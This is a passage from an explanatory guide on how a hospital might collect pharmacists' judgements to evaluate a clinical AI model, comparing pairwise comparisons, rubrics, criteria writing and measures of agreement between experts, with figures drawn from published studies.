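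Comparisons also had the advantage of collecting more judgements per answer. A lawyer who compares three answers in pairs judges each answer twice, but with a rubric she scores each only once. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, studied English exam essays and concluded that the number of judgements could explain any advantage of comparisons over ordinary marking. The fairest test is probably what each method achieves in the same amount of expert time. Comparisons still do well on that test, because a lawyer could make three comparisons in less time than she needed for two rubric scores.

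### Quality or length?

In 99.3% of the pairs, the answer from the higher level was the longer one. A rule that always picked the longer answer would have chosen the higher-level answer much more often than the lawyers did, which makes it hard to know what the lawyers were rewarding.

Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 of their comparisons with the lengths reversed. The researchers kept the excellent answer and had the same model write a longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the new version was 2,000. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

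If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the effect of length is half the drop, or 13.3 points, about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The other 7 points would give a win rate of 57% between answers of equal length. These estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share of the advantage that remains. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a longer legal answer can contain more useful analysis.

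Snorkel AI, Yang and colleagues' data partner, suggested in May that the advantage of comparisons came from the method itself, and did not mention length. That now looks too strong, because a win rate of 57% is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. However, the two figures cover different sets of pairs, and nobody has adjusted the rubric scores for length.

The intended order may also not match what senior lawyers value. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.6% for those with three years or less. The senior group had only seven lawyers and the junior group three, so the difference may be due to chance. But it could also mean that the prompts produced work that fits a junior lawyer's idea of excellence.

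AI judges seem to be swayed by style too. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answer in each pair that an AI judge had rejected, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time in comparisons, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately. Irrelevant differences probably stand out more when two answers are side by side.

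*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that AI judges were more reliable when comparing answers than when scoring them one at a time, but that they favoured the answer shown first by 8.6 points. Human experts may be less susceptible to such biases, but the precautions take little effort. The hospital can choose answers of similar length, format them identically and swap their positions in half of the pairs.

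The hospital should also consider allowing ties. Yang and colleagues told their lawyers to choose even when it felt like a coin toss, to get as much information as possible from each vote. But a forced choice can create a winner where there is no real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), AI judges gave the two options in many pairs nearly identical scores, yet picked a winner when forced to and often changed their pick when asked again. If two versions of the assistant are equally good, the hospital would want to know that before paying for the new one.

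### Where rubrics are still the better choice

Harvey's experts wrote the rubrics in *JudgmentBench* to test whether AI systems could do legal work, not to separate three grades of answer from one capable model. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different grades on each criterion, the answers tied about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, and most of those matched completeness. An "intermediate" answer that covered all the expected points could therefore score as well as an excellent one. Other rubrics might have done better, so the result is weak evidence against rubrics in general.

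Yang and colleagues still see a use for rubrics when people need to know what a system does well or badly. If version A beats version B in 60% of comparisons, the hospital knows which to install but not what to fix. A rubric might show that 30% of answers leave out the next blood test, which is a specific problem the hospital can fix. The hospital can also show an auditor exactly what it checked. Rubrics also work on single answers, which suits the hospital's log because it has only one answer to each question. To use comparisons, the hospital would have to generate a second answer.

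*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) supports this division of labour. Experts ranked long scientific reports by overall preference and also rated specific qualities, so that the researchers could check whether an automatic test of the same qualities agreed with them. On 60 pairs of reports, the automatic score for covering the necessary points matched the experts' overall preference 25% of the time and their direct ratings of coverage 58% of the time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that preferences are suitable for comparing whole systems, but that measuring a particular quality requires asking about it directly. Adding the ratings increased the time needed to rank three reports from 45–50 minutes to 90 minutes.

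Experts can also combine scoring and comparison by judging which of two answers is better on each of several dimensions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), evaluators compared two answers on five dimensions, using a five-point preference scale for each. A pharmacist could compare two versions this way on dosing and on monitoring. The hospital would then learn which version was better on each, but still not whether either was good enough.

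### Whole answers or single sentences

Whichever form it chooses, the hospital also has to decide how much text each judgement should cover. Bologna and colleagues tested this on 100 real patient questions from a health app, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers, with three rating each one. They rated some answers as a whole and others by judging six randomly chosen sentences in context. The table gives their agreement as Randolph's kappa, where 1 again means perfect agreement. The sentence column has two figures because Bologna and colleagues processed the sentence ratings in two ways.

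| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

This pattern makes sense because a physician can usually check a fact within its sentence, but needs the rest of the answer to judge whether a sentence is relevant. To judge whether an answer communicates the risks, she has to notice what is missing, which she can't see from a highlighted sentence. The pharmacists would face the same problem with a missing blood test, so they should judge omissions on the whole answer, preferably with a checklist.

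The high agreement on correctness deserves some caution because nearly all the sentences were correct, and Randolph's kappa does not adjust for that. Physicians would have reached perfect agreement by approving every sentence without reading it.

Rating answers sentence by sentence did seem to reduce the influence of length. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and their correctness score rose from 0.78 when raters judged whole answers to 0.99 when they judged sentences. GPT-4's score rose less, from 0.92 to 0.98.

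Rating whole answers took 239 seconds on average, and rating sentence by sentence took 460. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences per answer gave similar results to rating six (a correlation above 0.8) at about half the cost. Sampling sentences is a sensible way to estimate a system's average quality but a poor way to find individual dangerous answers. If one of an answer's eight sentences contains the wrong dose, a random sample of three will miss it five times out of eight.

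### What 60 hours can buy

At the median times in *JudgmentBench*, the pharmacists could complete 1,875 comparisons or about 760 rubric scores in their 60 hours. The real numbers will almost certainly be lower.

Medians are a poor basis for planning expert time because a few slow cases can take up a lot of it. Yang and colleagues' lawyers averaged 4.8 minutes per judgement across both methods, even without the 56 longest records, whereas an equal mix at the two median times would have averaged 3.3 minutes. Planning by the average would cut the number of judgements by about 30%. The estimate of 760 rubric scores also applies only if somebody has already written the rubrics. The entry test and the repeated answers take 11 of the pharmacists' 60 hours. The remaining 49 hours would allow about 1,530 comparisons or 620 rubric scores at the median times.

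The lawyers also can't have read everything closely. At 238 words a minute, an average reading speed for non-fiction, a person can read about 460 words in 1.92 minutes. In half of the pairs, one answer was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. The lawyers had often seen one or both answers in an earlier pair, which saved time, and their instructions allowed them to skim long documents. In *Howzat?* (2024), people comparing hints for novice programmers took about 75 seconds over the first pair and about 20 seconds per pair by the end, and probably didn't read most of the hints in full. A pharmacist who skims an answer may miss an important error in a single number.

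Comparing more demanding work takes far longer. At the pace of the *GDPval* graders, experts would finish fewer than 60 comparisons in 60 hours. On very short items, comparisons may save no time over ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparisons were not significantly faster than ratings, which took about ten seconds each, because people had twice as much to read.

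The hospital's case is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the pharmacist spends seven of the ten minutes per answer reading the patient's record and three on the answer itself. A comparison then takes 13 minutes, because she reads the record once and two answers. In 49 hours, the group would get 294 scores or 226 comparisons, so comparisons would no longer be faster. The split is a guess, but the hospital can check it by timing one pharmacist on five answers and five pairs, which should take about two hours. If the record does take most of the time, she should do more with each case while she has it open, for example by both scoring and correcting the answer.

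Comparisons use the pharmacists' time even less efficiently when the aim is to place individual answers on a scale. If each answer has to appear in ten comparisons, even 1,875 comparisons would cover at most 375 answers, about half as many as the pharmacists could score with a rubric in the same time. Comparisons are more efficient when the hospital only wants to know which of two versions to install, because every comparison then counts towards that decision.

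| Purpose | Form to ask for | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the assistant is safe enough to use | Pass or fail, with a grade for severity | Agree on what counts as a failure first |
| Choose between two versions | Comparisons | Match length, swap positions, consider allowing ties |
| Find out what to fix | Rubric scores, or critiques if the faults are still unknown | The rubric can miss faults that nobody listed |
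| Follow quality over time | Graded or rubric scores | Keep the scale and the criteria the same |
| Check facts such as doses | Sentence-by-sentence ratings | Read every sentence if one error could do harm |
| Find missing warnings | A checklist applied to the whole answer | Physicians agreed poorly on this without one |
| Prepare criteria or instruct an AI judge | Critiques and corrections | Someone has to sort them |
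| Train a reward model | Comparisons or graded scores | The model may learn to reward length |
| Give the model examples to imitate | Worked examples and corrected drafts | Look for existing examples before paying for new ones |

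## Writing criteria with an expert

The hospital group needs written criteria before it can score answers with a rubric. The pharmacists have to supply the judgement, but an engineer without their training can choose the cases, take notes and draft the wording. The table shows one way to organise the work. The times are guesses and add up to about 17 of the remaining 49 hours.

| Step | Expert time |
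|---|---|
| Judge 30 answers from the log aloud | One pharmacist, 7.5 hours |
| Describe difficult past cases | Two pharmacists, 1 hour each |
| Contrast good and bad answers, then agree on criteria and weights | Two pharmacists, 2 hours each |
| Try the rubric on ten new answers | Two pharmacists, 1 hour 40 minutes each |

### Drawing out an expert's reasons

The engineer picks real answers from the log that cover different drugs, wards and kinds of staff, including some that users complained about. A pharmacist reads each one alongside the patient's record, passes or fails it, and explains why while the engineer records her. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide based on work with more than 30 companies, recommends a similar routine with written critiques detailed enough for a new employee to understand. Its author starts with about 30 examples and continues until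 no new kinds of failure appear.

This rule of thumb works better for common failures than for rare ones. A random sample of 30 answers has a 4% chance of missing a failure that affects one answer in ten, but a 55% chance of missing one that affects one in fifty. The pharmacists will have to supply some of the rare failures from memory.

The critical decision method is a way of interviewing experts about difficult incidents they remember. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying how fire commanders make decisions. The expert first describes one incident without interruption. She and the interviewer then put the events on a timeline and mark the points where she could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen and which options she considered. Finally, he asks what a less experienced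 colleague would have missed.

One of the hospital's pharmacists might recall a patient whose tacrolimus dose stayed low for two weeks after the antifungal course ended, which put the transplanted organ at risk. The interviewer can turn that story into a criterion about raising the dose again, which the pharmacist might not have thought of while reading answers that left out that step. People often remember events as neater than they were, so the interviewer should choose recent incidents and check the story against the record.

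Comparing answers can also bring out tacit knowledge. In the repertory grid, a method the psychologist George Kelly published in the 1950s, the interviewer shows the expert three items and asks how two are alike but different from the third. A pharmacist comparing three answers might reply that two set a date for the next blood test and the third leaves it to the ward. "Sets a date" and "leaves it to the ward" then become the two ends of a scale. After several triples, she rates all the answers on every scale. A scale that separates the answers she passed from those she failed is a good candidate for a criterion. If two scales get nearly identical ratings, they are probably the same criterion in different words.

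*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool for improving AI scoring that applies a similar idea. Users look for what answers with the same score have in common and what separates them from answers with other scores. According to the paper, the resulting rules must also cover every remaining input, including unusual ones, which a handful of contrasts won't achieve.

### Turning reasons into a score

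The engineer now rewrites the recorded reasons as criteria. Each should cover one thing that a reader can check from the answer and the patient's record. This is hard to do. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical test, gave its physicians 73 general criteria for reference. One is whether developers have set up a way for users to give feedback, which a reader can't check from an answer. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) points to a more common fault. A phrase such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" is easy to read, but the score depends on how the grader interprets "appropriately".

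To set the weights, the pharmacists can give the most important criterion ten points and place the others relative to it. They should avoid giving points for the right dose and also taking points away for the wrong one, because that counts the same mistake twice. Dhole and colleagues give the usual formula:

score = Σ pᵢmᵢ / Σ⁺ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The sum in the denominator, Σ⁺, includes only the positive weights. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100%, and an answer with enough harmful content can score below zero.

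Suppose a patient takes 3 mg of tacrolimus twice a day and is about to start the antifungal. The hospital's protocol (invented for this example) is to cut the dose to a third and measure the tacrolimus level within three days. The assistant explains the interaction, cuts the dose to 1 mg twice a day, and tells the ward to monitor levels closely and report any tremor. It adds that the patient's kidney function is stable, although the record contains no recent result. It doesn't mention what to do when the antifungal course ends.

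| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the tacrolimus dose required by the protocol | +10 | Yes |
| Recommends early monitoring of the tacrolimus level | +8 | Disputed |
| Says to review the tacrolimus dose when the antifungal stops | +6 | No |
| Names at least one sign of excess tacrolimus to report | +4 | Yes |
| Explains that the antifungal raises tacrolimus levels | +2 | Yes |
| States a fact about the patient that is not in the record | −6 | Yes |

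One pharmacist accepts "monitor closely" as early monitoring, but her colleague doesn't because a busy ward might wait for next week's routine blood test. The positive weights total 30, so the answer scores 18/30 (60%) by the first reading and 10/30 (33%) by the second. The pharmacists agree that the ward needs a date, and the engineer rewrites the criterion as "gives a date or interval for the next tacrolimus level that falls within three days of the first antifungal dose". The answer now clearly fails the criterion and scores 33%.

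The new wording then has to work on new cases. In one of the ten, the patient had already taken the antifungal for five days when the ward asked, so no answer could meet the criterion. The engineer could rewrite it again, but might then break it for the earlier cases. Compton and Jansen proposed ripple-down rules in 1988 to deal with this problem, after maintaining an Australian expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. The old rule stays as it is, and the expert attaches an exception to it:

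- IF the patient is starting the antifungal, the answer must set a tacrolimus level within three days of the first dose,
- EXCEPT IF the patient has already taken it for more than three days without a level, in which case the answer must ask for one the same day.

The exception's condition must be true of the new case and false of every earlier case that the old rule handled correctly, so the engineer keeps those earlier cases and checks each new exception against them. Compton and Jansen argued that experts make up their reasons to justify a judgement in a particular context, so nobody should expect those reasons to hold everywhere. However, long chains of exceptions are hard to read.

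A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for a serious error with points from other criteria, however well the criteria are worded. An answer that leaves the tacrolimus dose unchanged but does everything else right would score 20/30, or 67%, twice as much as the answer that got the dose right. The hospital can prevent this with a gate that fails any answer with the wrong dose, whatever its total.

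Dhole and colleagues go further and have language models turn rubrics into short programs with branches and overrides. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, for example, a program can reward alternatives and penalise amoxicillin. But on pairs of medical answers, their best programs picked the better answer 53% of the time, compared with 52% for an AI judge using the plain-language criteria and 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 64% without any rubric. These rubrics were short and general, so branches could still help in a more specific one, but for now arithmetic supports the gate more than experiments do.

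### Criteria drift

The pharmacists will probably change their criteria as they read more answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift. They had built EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them. The user marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine practitioners who used language models in real products tried EvalGen. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Even people who graded first kept refining their criteria, and some changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues concluded that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging outputs.

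A study of nine people working on one task can show that drift happens, but not how common or how large it is. Later studies suggest that drift isn't always an improvement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers grew more familiar with the criteria over two rounds but did not necessarily become more accurate. They merged separate criteria by intuition and tended to judge credibility by the number of sources instead of whether the sources were genuine or relevant. An expert who revises a criterion may therefore have learned something, or may only have got used to the assistant's style.

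Drift can also make a system appear to improve. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two waves, with some ideas repeated in both, and subtracted each person's change on the repeated ideas from their second-wave ratings. The hospital could do the same with the answers it slips in twice. If a pharmacist's scores for the repeats rise by four points and the new version of the assistant scores ten points higher than the old one, the real gain is probably about six points.

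While scoring the first 30 answers, the pharmacists can change any criterion if they name the case that prompted the change. Once the trial on new answers is over, the hospital should freeze the wording and rescore the earlier answers with it. Those answers shaped the rubric, so their scores can't serve as held-out labels.

### A team that wrote criteria with experts

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study of a university team in the summer of 2025. The team's three developers were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching, with help from the university's teaching consultants. Szymanski joined the team and recorded about 71 hours of observations.

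The developers first drafted criteria from best-practice guides they found online, but decided the result was too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, for a total of nine hours of expert time. The experts edited the draft in a shared document, reviewed the chatbot's answers alongside an AI judge's scores, and then tried the chatbot themselves. Each mismatch between the judge's scores and the experts' own opinions pointed to unclear wording or a badly chosen scale.

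Even so, the changes were small. The experts couldn't rerun the judge after an edit to see whether it had helped. Some also kept losing track of the task and describing the chatbot they wanted, because they were assessing criteria for a judge that assessed a chatbot. One asked to see the criteria beforehand so she could connect them to her own work. The hospital can avoid much of this by sending the draft a few days early and rescoring an answer or two after each change.

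The experts found scoring with the finished criteria so tedious that the developers took it over, believing they now had a reasonable sense of how an expert would apply the criteria. This is risky in medicine unless someone first compares the developers' scores with an expert's on the same answers.

The experts took part out of curiosity, for the pay, and because they trusted colleagues at their own university. They said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. One sceptic thought it useful to include a doubter. Typing practice conversations for the training data tired the experts quickly, and one managed only two or three at a time and suggested speaking instead. She also worried about handing over her "tips and tricks" to a system that might take her job.

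Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state how each expert contribution will be used. They also suggest agreements that limit its use to one organisation, and credit for the experts, such as authorship. The evidence comes from a single team at one university. Nobody measured whether the experts' edits made the scores more accurate, though one developer guessed that expert help would improve the criteria from six out of ten to nine.

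### How the large rubrics were made

Physicians wrote criteria for individual cases in both HealthBench and *ClinConsensus*, but the two differ in almost every other design choice. The figures come from Zheng and colleagues' comparison of the two.

| | HealthBench | ClinConsensus |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,000 conversations, largely generated by models | 2,500 cases from physicians' experience or de-identified records |
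| Physicians | 262 | 141, including reviewers |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 75,000 |
| Criteria per case | Median of 11 | Always 30 |
| Weights | Positive and negative | None |

Experts also wrote the criteria for PRBench and ProfBench, two tests of professional work in fields such as law and finance. Chen and colleagues report that the experts worked without help from a language model. Dhole and colleagues report that both tests give weights to their criteria.

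Zheng and colleagues chose 30 criteria per case after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. A fixed number makes cases easier to compare, but because the criteria are unweighted, missing an emergency loses no more points than omitting an explanation. Their main score is zero for any answer that meets fewer than ten criteria, so that a few scattered points don't add up to a respectable average. However, any ten criteria are enough to reach that threshold. They leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

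A physician spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case, depending on its difficulty, and another physician spent two to four hours reviewing it. At that rate, the hospital's remaining 49 hours would be enough for two to four cases. Zheng and colleagues put the total cost at about 1.6 million yuan, which they call an order-of-magnitude figure. Their figures imply 35,000 to 40,000 hours of work, so the cost comes to little more than 40 yuan an hour, or about six dollars. The estimate is a poor guide to what such work would cost elsewhere.

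Physicians also answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians scored the answers. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Eleven AI models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on the full test, as scored by an AI judge that was stricter than physicians. A long checklist favours long, thorough answers, while a busy physician writes what the case needs, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the models are better doctors. The hospital can check its own rubric by scoring a few notes that its pharmacists wrote during ordinary care. If a note that all three consider excellent gets 40%, the rubric is probably too demanding or covers the wrong things.

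### Reusing criteria across cases

The hospital can't afford a separate rubric for every question, so most of its criteria will have to apply to many answers. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to extract such criteria from HealthBench. They took the physicians' criteria for tasks involving health data, the theme on which leading models did worst. A program grouped the criteria by meaning, for example putting a ban on inventing laboratory results with a requirement to report a patient's details accurately. Experts then corrected the groups and removed outliers. Two of them checked 500 assignments, a tenth of the total, and judged 95% correct. The result was 29 general criteria.

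Some criteria don't suit every question, so a language model rates each one's relevance on a five-point scale and keeps only the most relevant. Its selection matched the human rubrics 83% of the time, and applying all 29 criteria to every question hurt performance. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues found that models trained with these criteria did about as well as models trained with the original case-by-case ones when tested on rubrics written by people.

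The savings came after physicians had written thousands of specific criteria. The hospital has no such collection, but it can instead start with a few shared criteria and add specific ones where those fail. Five of the six criteria in the tacrolimus example would suit most questions about drug interactions if the drug names were replaced with blanks, and the sixth, on invented facts, suits any question.

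Shared criteria alone would probably make the assistant look better than it is. In *ClinConsensus*, models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about a case's clinical content. The pharmacists' time is therefore best spent on the clinical details, such as the dose and the date of the blood test.

### Criteria drafted by a model

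Pharmacists could correct a rubric that a language model drafts in seconds, instead of starting with their own judgements, but the evidence for this approach is mixed. Chen and colleagues describe a project in which models drafted rubrics, experts refined them once, and AI judges then applied them. Human raters agreed more often when they shared these rubrics. That is encouraging, but raters can also agree because the rubric they share is missing a criterion. The survey also cites evidence that rubrics written by models can be much worse than those written by people, and that a poor rubric can mislead a reward model. Dhole and colleagues found a smaller error in a model-written scoring program, which had a stated maximum of 20 points but whose positive parts added up to only 19.

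In the workshops that Szymanski and colleagues observed, developers drafted the criteria and the experts mostly polished the wording. People who are given a finished list may find it easier to improve each item than to notice what is missing, so the pharmacists should judge their 30 answers first. The model can then draft criteria from their recorded reasons. A second draft, based on the protocol alone, may reveal points that nobody mentioned. The engineer can also plant two wrong criteria in the draft to check whether the pharmacists are reading it closely enough.

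### Keeping criteria up to date

A criterion that is right when an expert writes it can be wrong a year later. If the hospital shortens the deadline for the first tacrolimus level from three days to two, the rubric will keep rewarding answers that follow the old protocol. Similarly, after the EU extended the AI Act's deadlines in July 2026, a criterion that required the original dates would have failed correct answers.

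Each criterion therefore needs a short record with its wording, weight, author and date, the case that prompted it, and the exact section and edition of the guideline or statute behind it. In an example about a 62-year-old man with chest pain, *ClinConsensus* links each feature of the case to an expectation based on guidelines and then to the matching criteria. The record should also name the country, because expectations may differ elsewhere. One of the shared criteria in *ClinConsensus* puts Chinese guidelines ahead of all others. Chen and colleagues mention rubrics built from the structure of court judgments, where the legal source is known from the start.

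When a source changes, the engineer can look up every criterion that depends on it and ask a pharmacist about only those. Some criteria are based only on a pharmacist's experience, so no new edition will prompt a review. These need a scheduled review, perhaps once a year. The hospital should keep the old version of the rubric and score the same set of answers with the old and new versions. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a drop in the average score comes from the assistant or from the new criteria.

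If an AI judge applies the rubric, the engineer also has to check that it responds to the new wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of the criteria but left the answers unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict only 16.8% of the time for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some unchanged verdicts may be legitimate, because an answer that never mentions a blood test fails both "recommends a blood test" and "advises against a blood test". A small model wrote the reversed criteria, though the researchers checked them by hand. But the figures are low enough to justify a quick test after every edit. To test the two-day deadline, the engineer needs one answer that schedules the blood test for the second day and one for the third. If the judge passes both, it is still applying the old rule.

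## Handling disagreement among experts

Two of the hospital's pharmacists disagreed over whether "monitor closely" counted as early monitoring, and a clearer criterion resolved the disagreement. Better wording won't resolve every disagreement, so the hospital group also needs to know how often its pharmacists disagree, why they do, and which judgement to record when it happens.

### Measuring agreement

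Suppose two pharmacists each pass or fail the same 50 answers.

| | Second pharmacist passes | Second pharmacist fails |
|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist passes | 35 | 5 |
| First pharmacist fails | 5 | 5 |

They give the same verdict on 40 answers, so their percentage agreement is 80%. That is less impressive than it sounds. Each of them passes 80% of the answers, so if they handed out verdicts at random at that rate, they would both pass 64% of answers and both fail 4%, and agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, measures how far the real agreement exceeds this chance level:

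κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The pharmacists agreed on 80% of the answers, and chance agreement was 68%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. If each pharmacist had passed half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

Kappa can therefore look poor just because failures are rare. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, warns about this and reports Gwet's AC1 as well, which estimates chance agreement differently. Three legal analysts all agreed on nine of ten citations, for a kappa of 0.86 and an AC1 of 0.88. The two are close because the sample mixed valid and invalid citations. For the pharmacists' table, AC1 would be 0.71, almost twice the kappa. It's therefore best to publish the whole table, which also shows, as neither statistic does, that when one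 pharmacist fails an answer, the other fails it only half the time.

### Why experts disagree

Sometimes experts disagree because they lack information or read the instructions differently. If the ward's question doesn't mention whether the patient has already started the antifungal, one pharmacist may assume that he has and the other that he hasn't.

Experts disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe three kinds of variation. Level noise is the difference in how strict people are across all cases. Pattern noise is the difference in how people react to particular cases, such as when a pharmacist worries more than her colleagues about kidney damage. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times.

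Finally, the field may not have settled the question. If no good study compares two schedules of blood tests, two careful pharmacists can prefer different ones indefinitely.

The hospital can often find the cause of a disagreement by asking each pharmacist for a one-line reason and then supplying any missing fact. If they then agree, the missing fact caused the disagreement. If they have the same facts but cite different guidelines, the question may be unsettled. The hospital can measure occasion noise, which is inconsistency in one person's judgements of the same answer, using the answers it slips in twice. A pharmacist who contradicts herself on two repeats in ten will probably contradict a colleague at least as often, and discussing principles won't prevent that.

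### What divides physicians

HealthBench has enough repeated judgements to study these causes. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In each case, physicians decided whether one answer met one criterion. Of the 29,511 cases, 94.1% had exactly two physicians judging them, and physicians disagreed on 22.5%.

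A few unusual physicians accounted for little of this disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most atypical physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No medical specialty differed significantly from another in pairwise comparisons. Physicians also didn't seem to agree more within their own specialty, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received, so they could have missed a real effect.

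Missing information mattered more. A separate panel of physicians had marked some questions as uncertain in ways that more context or clearer phrasing could resolve, and others as uncertain only because the medicine itself was uncertain.

| Type of question | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
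| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55, while genuine uncertainty had no measurable effect. A plausible explanation for this surprising result is that physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unclear, and many HealthBench criteria cover that kind of behaviour. The result doesn't show that experts agree on what to do when the evidence is weak. The effect of missing context may also be partly due to the criteria, since "asks for the right details" could be harder to judge than other criteria.

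Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. That figure understates the effect, because whether two people split on a single case is largely unpredictable even when the probability of a split is known. If filling the gaps reduced the 28.0% to 13.2%, about three in ten of the splits in the table would disappear.

Disagreement also peaked on borderline answers. Part of this effect is automatic, because the measure of quality was the share of physicians who passed an answer, and two physicians who split always produce a share of 50%. A weaker effect remained when the analysis left out the case in question. The paper also cites separate evidence from a study of breast biopsies, in which pathologists' verdicts matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% for atypia, the borderline category.

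If software could predict which answers would divide experts, the hospital could send only those to a second reader. The best model that used the wording and length of the material ranked a split case above a unanimous one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the hospital can't rely on software to choose its second readings.

### The 81.8% residual

The paper's headline figure comes from a model that attributes 2.4% of the variation in the labels to physicians and 15.8% to criteria, leaving a residual of 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural.

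But the model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes real differences between cases. Suppose one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, and both physicians agree that the first meets the criterion and the second fails it. The difference between the answers comes from neither the physician nor the criterion, so the model assigns it to the residual. The residual would therefore be large even if physicians never disagreed.

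The paper's other figures give a better estimate of kappa, about 0.36. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of judgements, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%. They split on 22.5% of cases, and nearly all cases had two raters, so observed agreement is 77.5%.

For pass-or-fail labels, 1 − κ is roughly the share of all variation that comes from people disagreeing about the same case. Here it is about 64%. Differences in physicians' general strictness account for 2.4 points of that, and the other 61 or 62 points are part of the residual. The residual also includes about 20 points of real differences between answers, so about three-quarters of it is noise of some kind. Nobody knows how much of this noise is structural, because no physician judged the same case twice. Without repeat judgements, lasting differences of opinion can't be separated from occasion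 noise, which averaging can reduce.

### More raters or more answers

The Spearman–Brown formula, which test designers have used since 1910, predicts how reliable an average becomes when more people contribute to it. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between this average and the average from another k raters of the same kind. It does not measure errors that all the raters share.

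After the entry test, the repeats and the work on criteria, the pharmacists have about 32 hours left, enough for 192 readings at ten minutes each. The table shows what those readings would achieve if the hospital's answers resembled the HealthBench cases, with r at 0.36 and a pass rate of 77%. The last column gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one.

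| Raters per answer | Answers covered | Reliability of each answer's average | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 0.36 | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 96 | 0.53 | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 64 | 0.63 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 38 | 0.74 | 4.8 points |

For a fixed number of expert ratings, assigning more raters to each answer makes each verdict more reliable but the overall pass rate less certain, because the hospital reviews fewer answers. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 on each answer would take 16 raters. To measure the assistant as a whole, the hospital should therefore review more answers, with one expert judging each. Using several raters per answer makes sense when a single verdict matters, for example when the answer will serve as a reference for checking an AI judge. The AI judge's measured agreement with experts can't rise far above the experts' agreement with each other.

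*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) simulated repeated studies by sampling from about 140,000 ratings of machine translations by experienced raters, then checked whether the studies ranked the translation systems in the same way. For the same number of ratings, rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

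By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. The kind of question probably explains part of the conflict. This line of research often uses data on matters such as toxicity, where people can differ without anyone being wrong, so one rating reveals little about what people in general think. There is more of a common standard when translation experts mark errors or pharmacists check a dose against a protocol.

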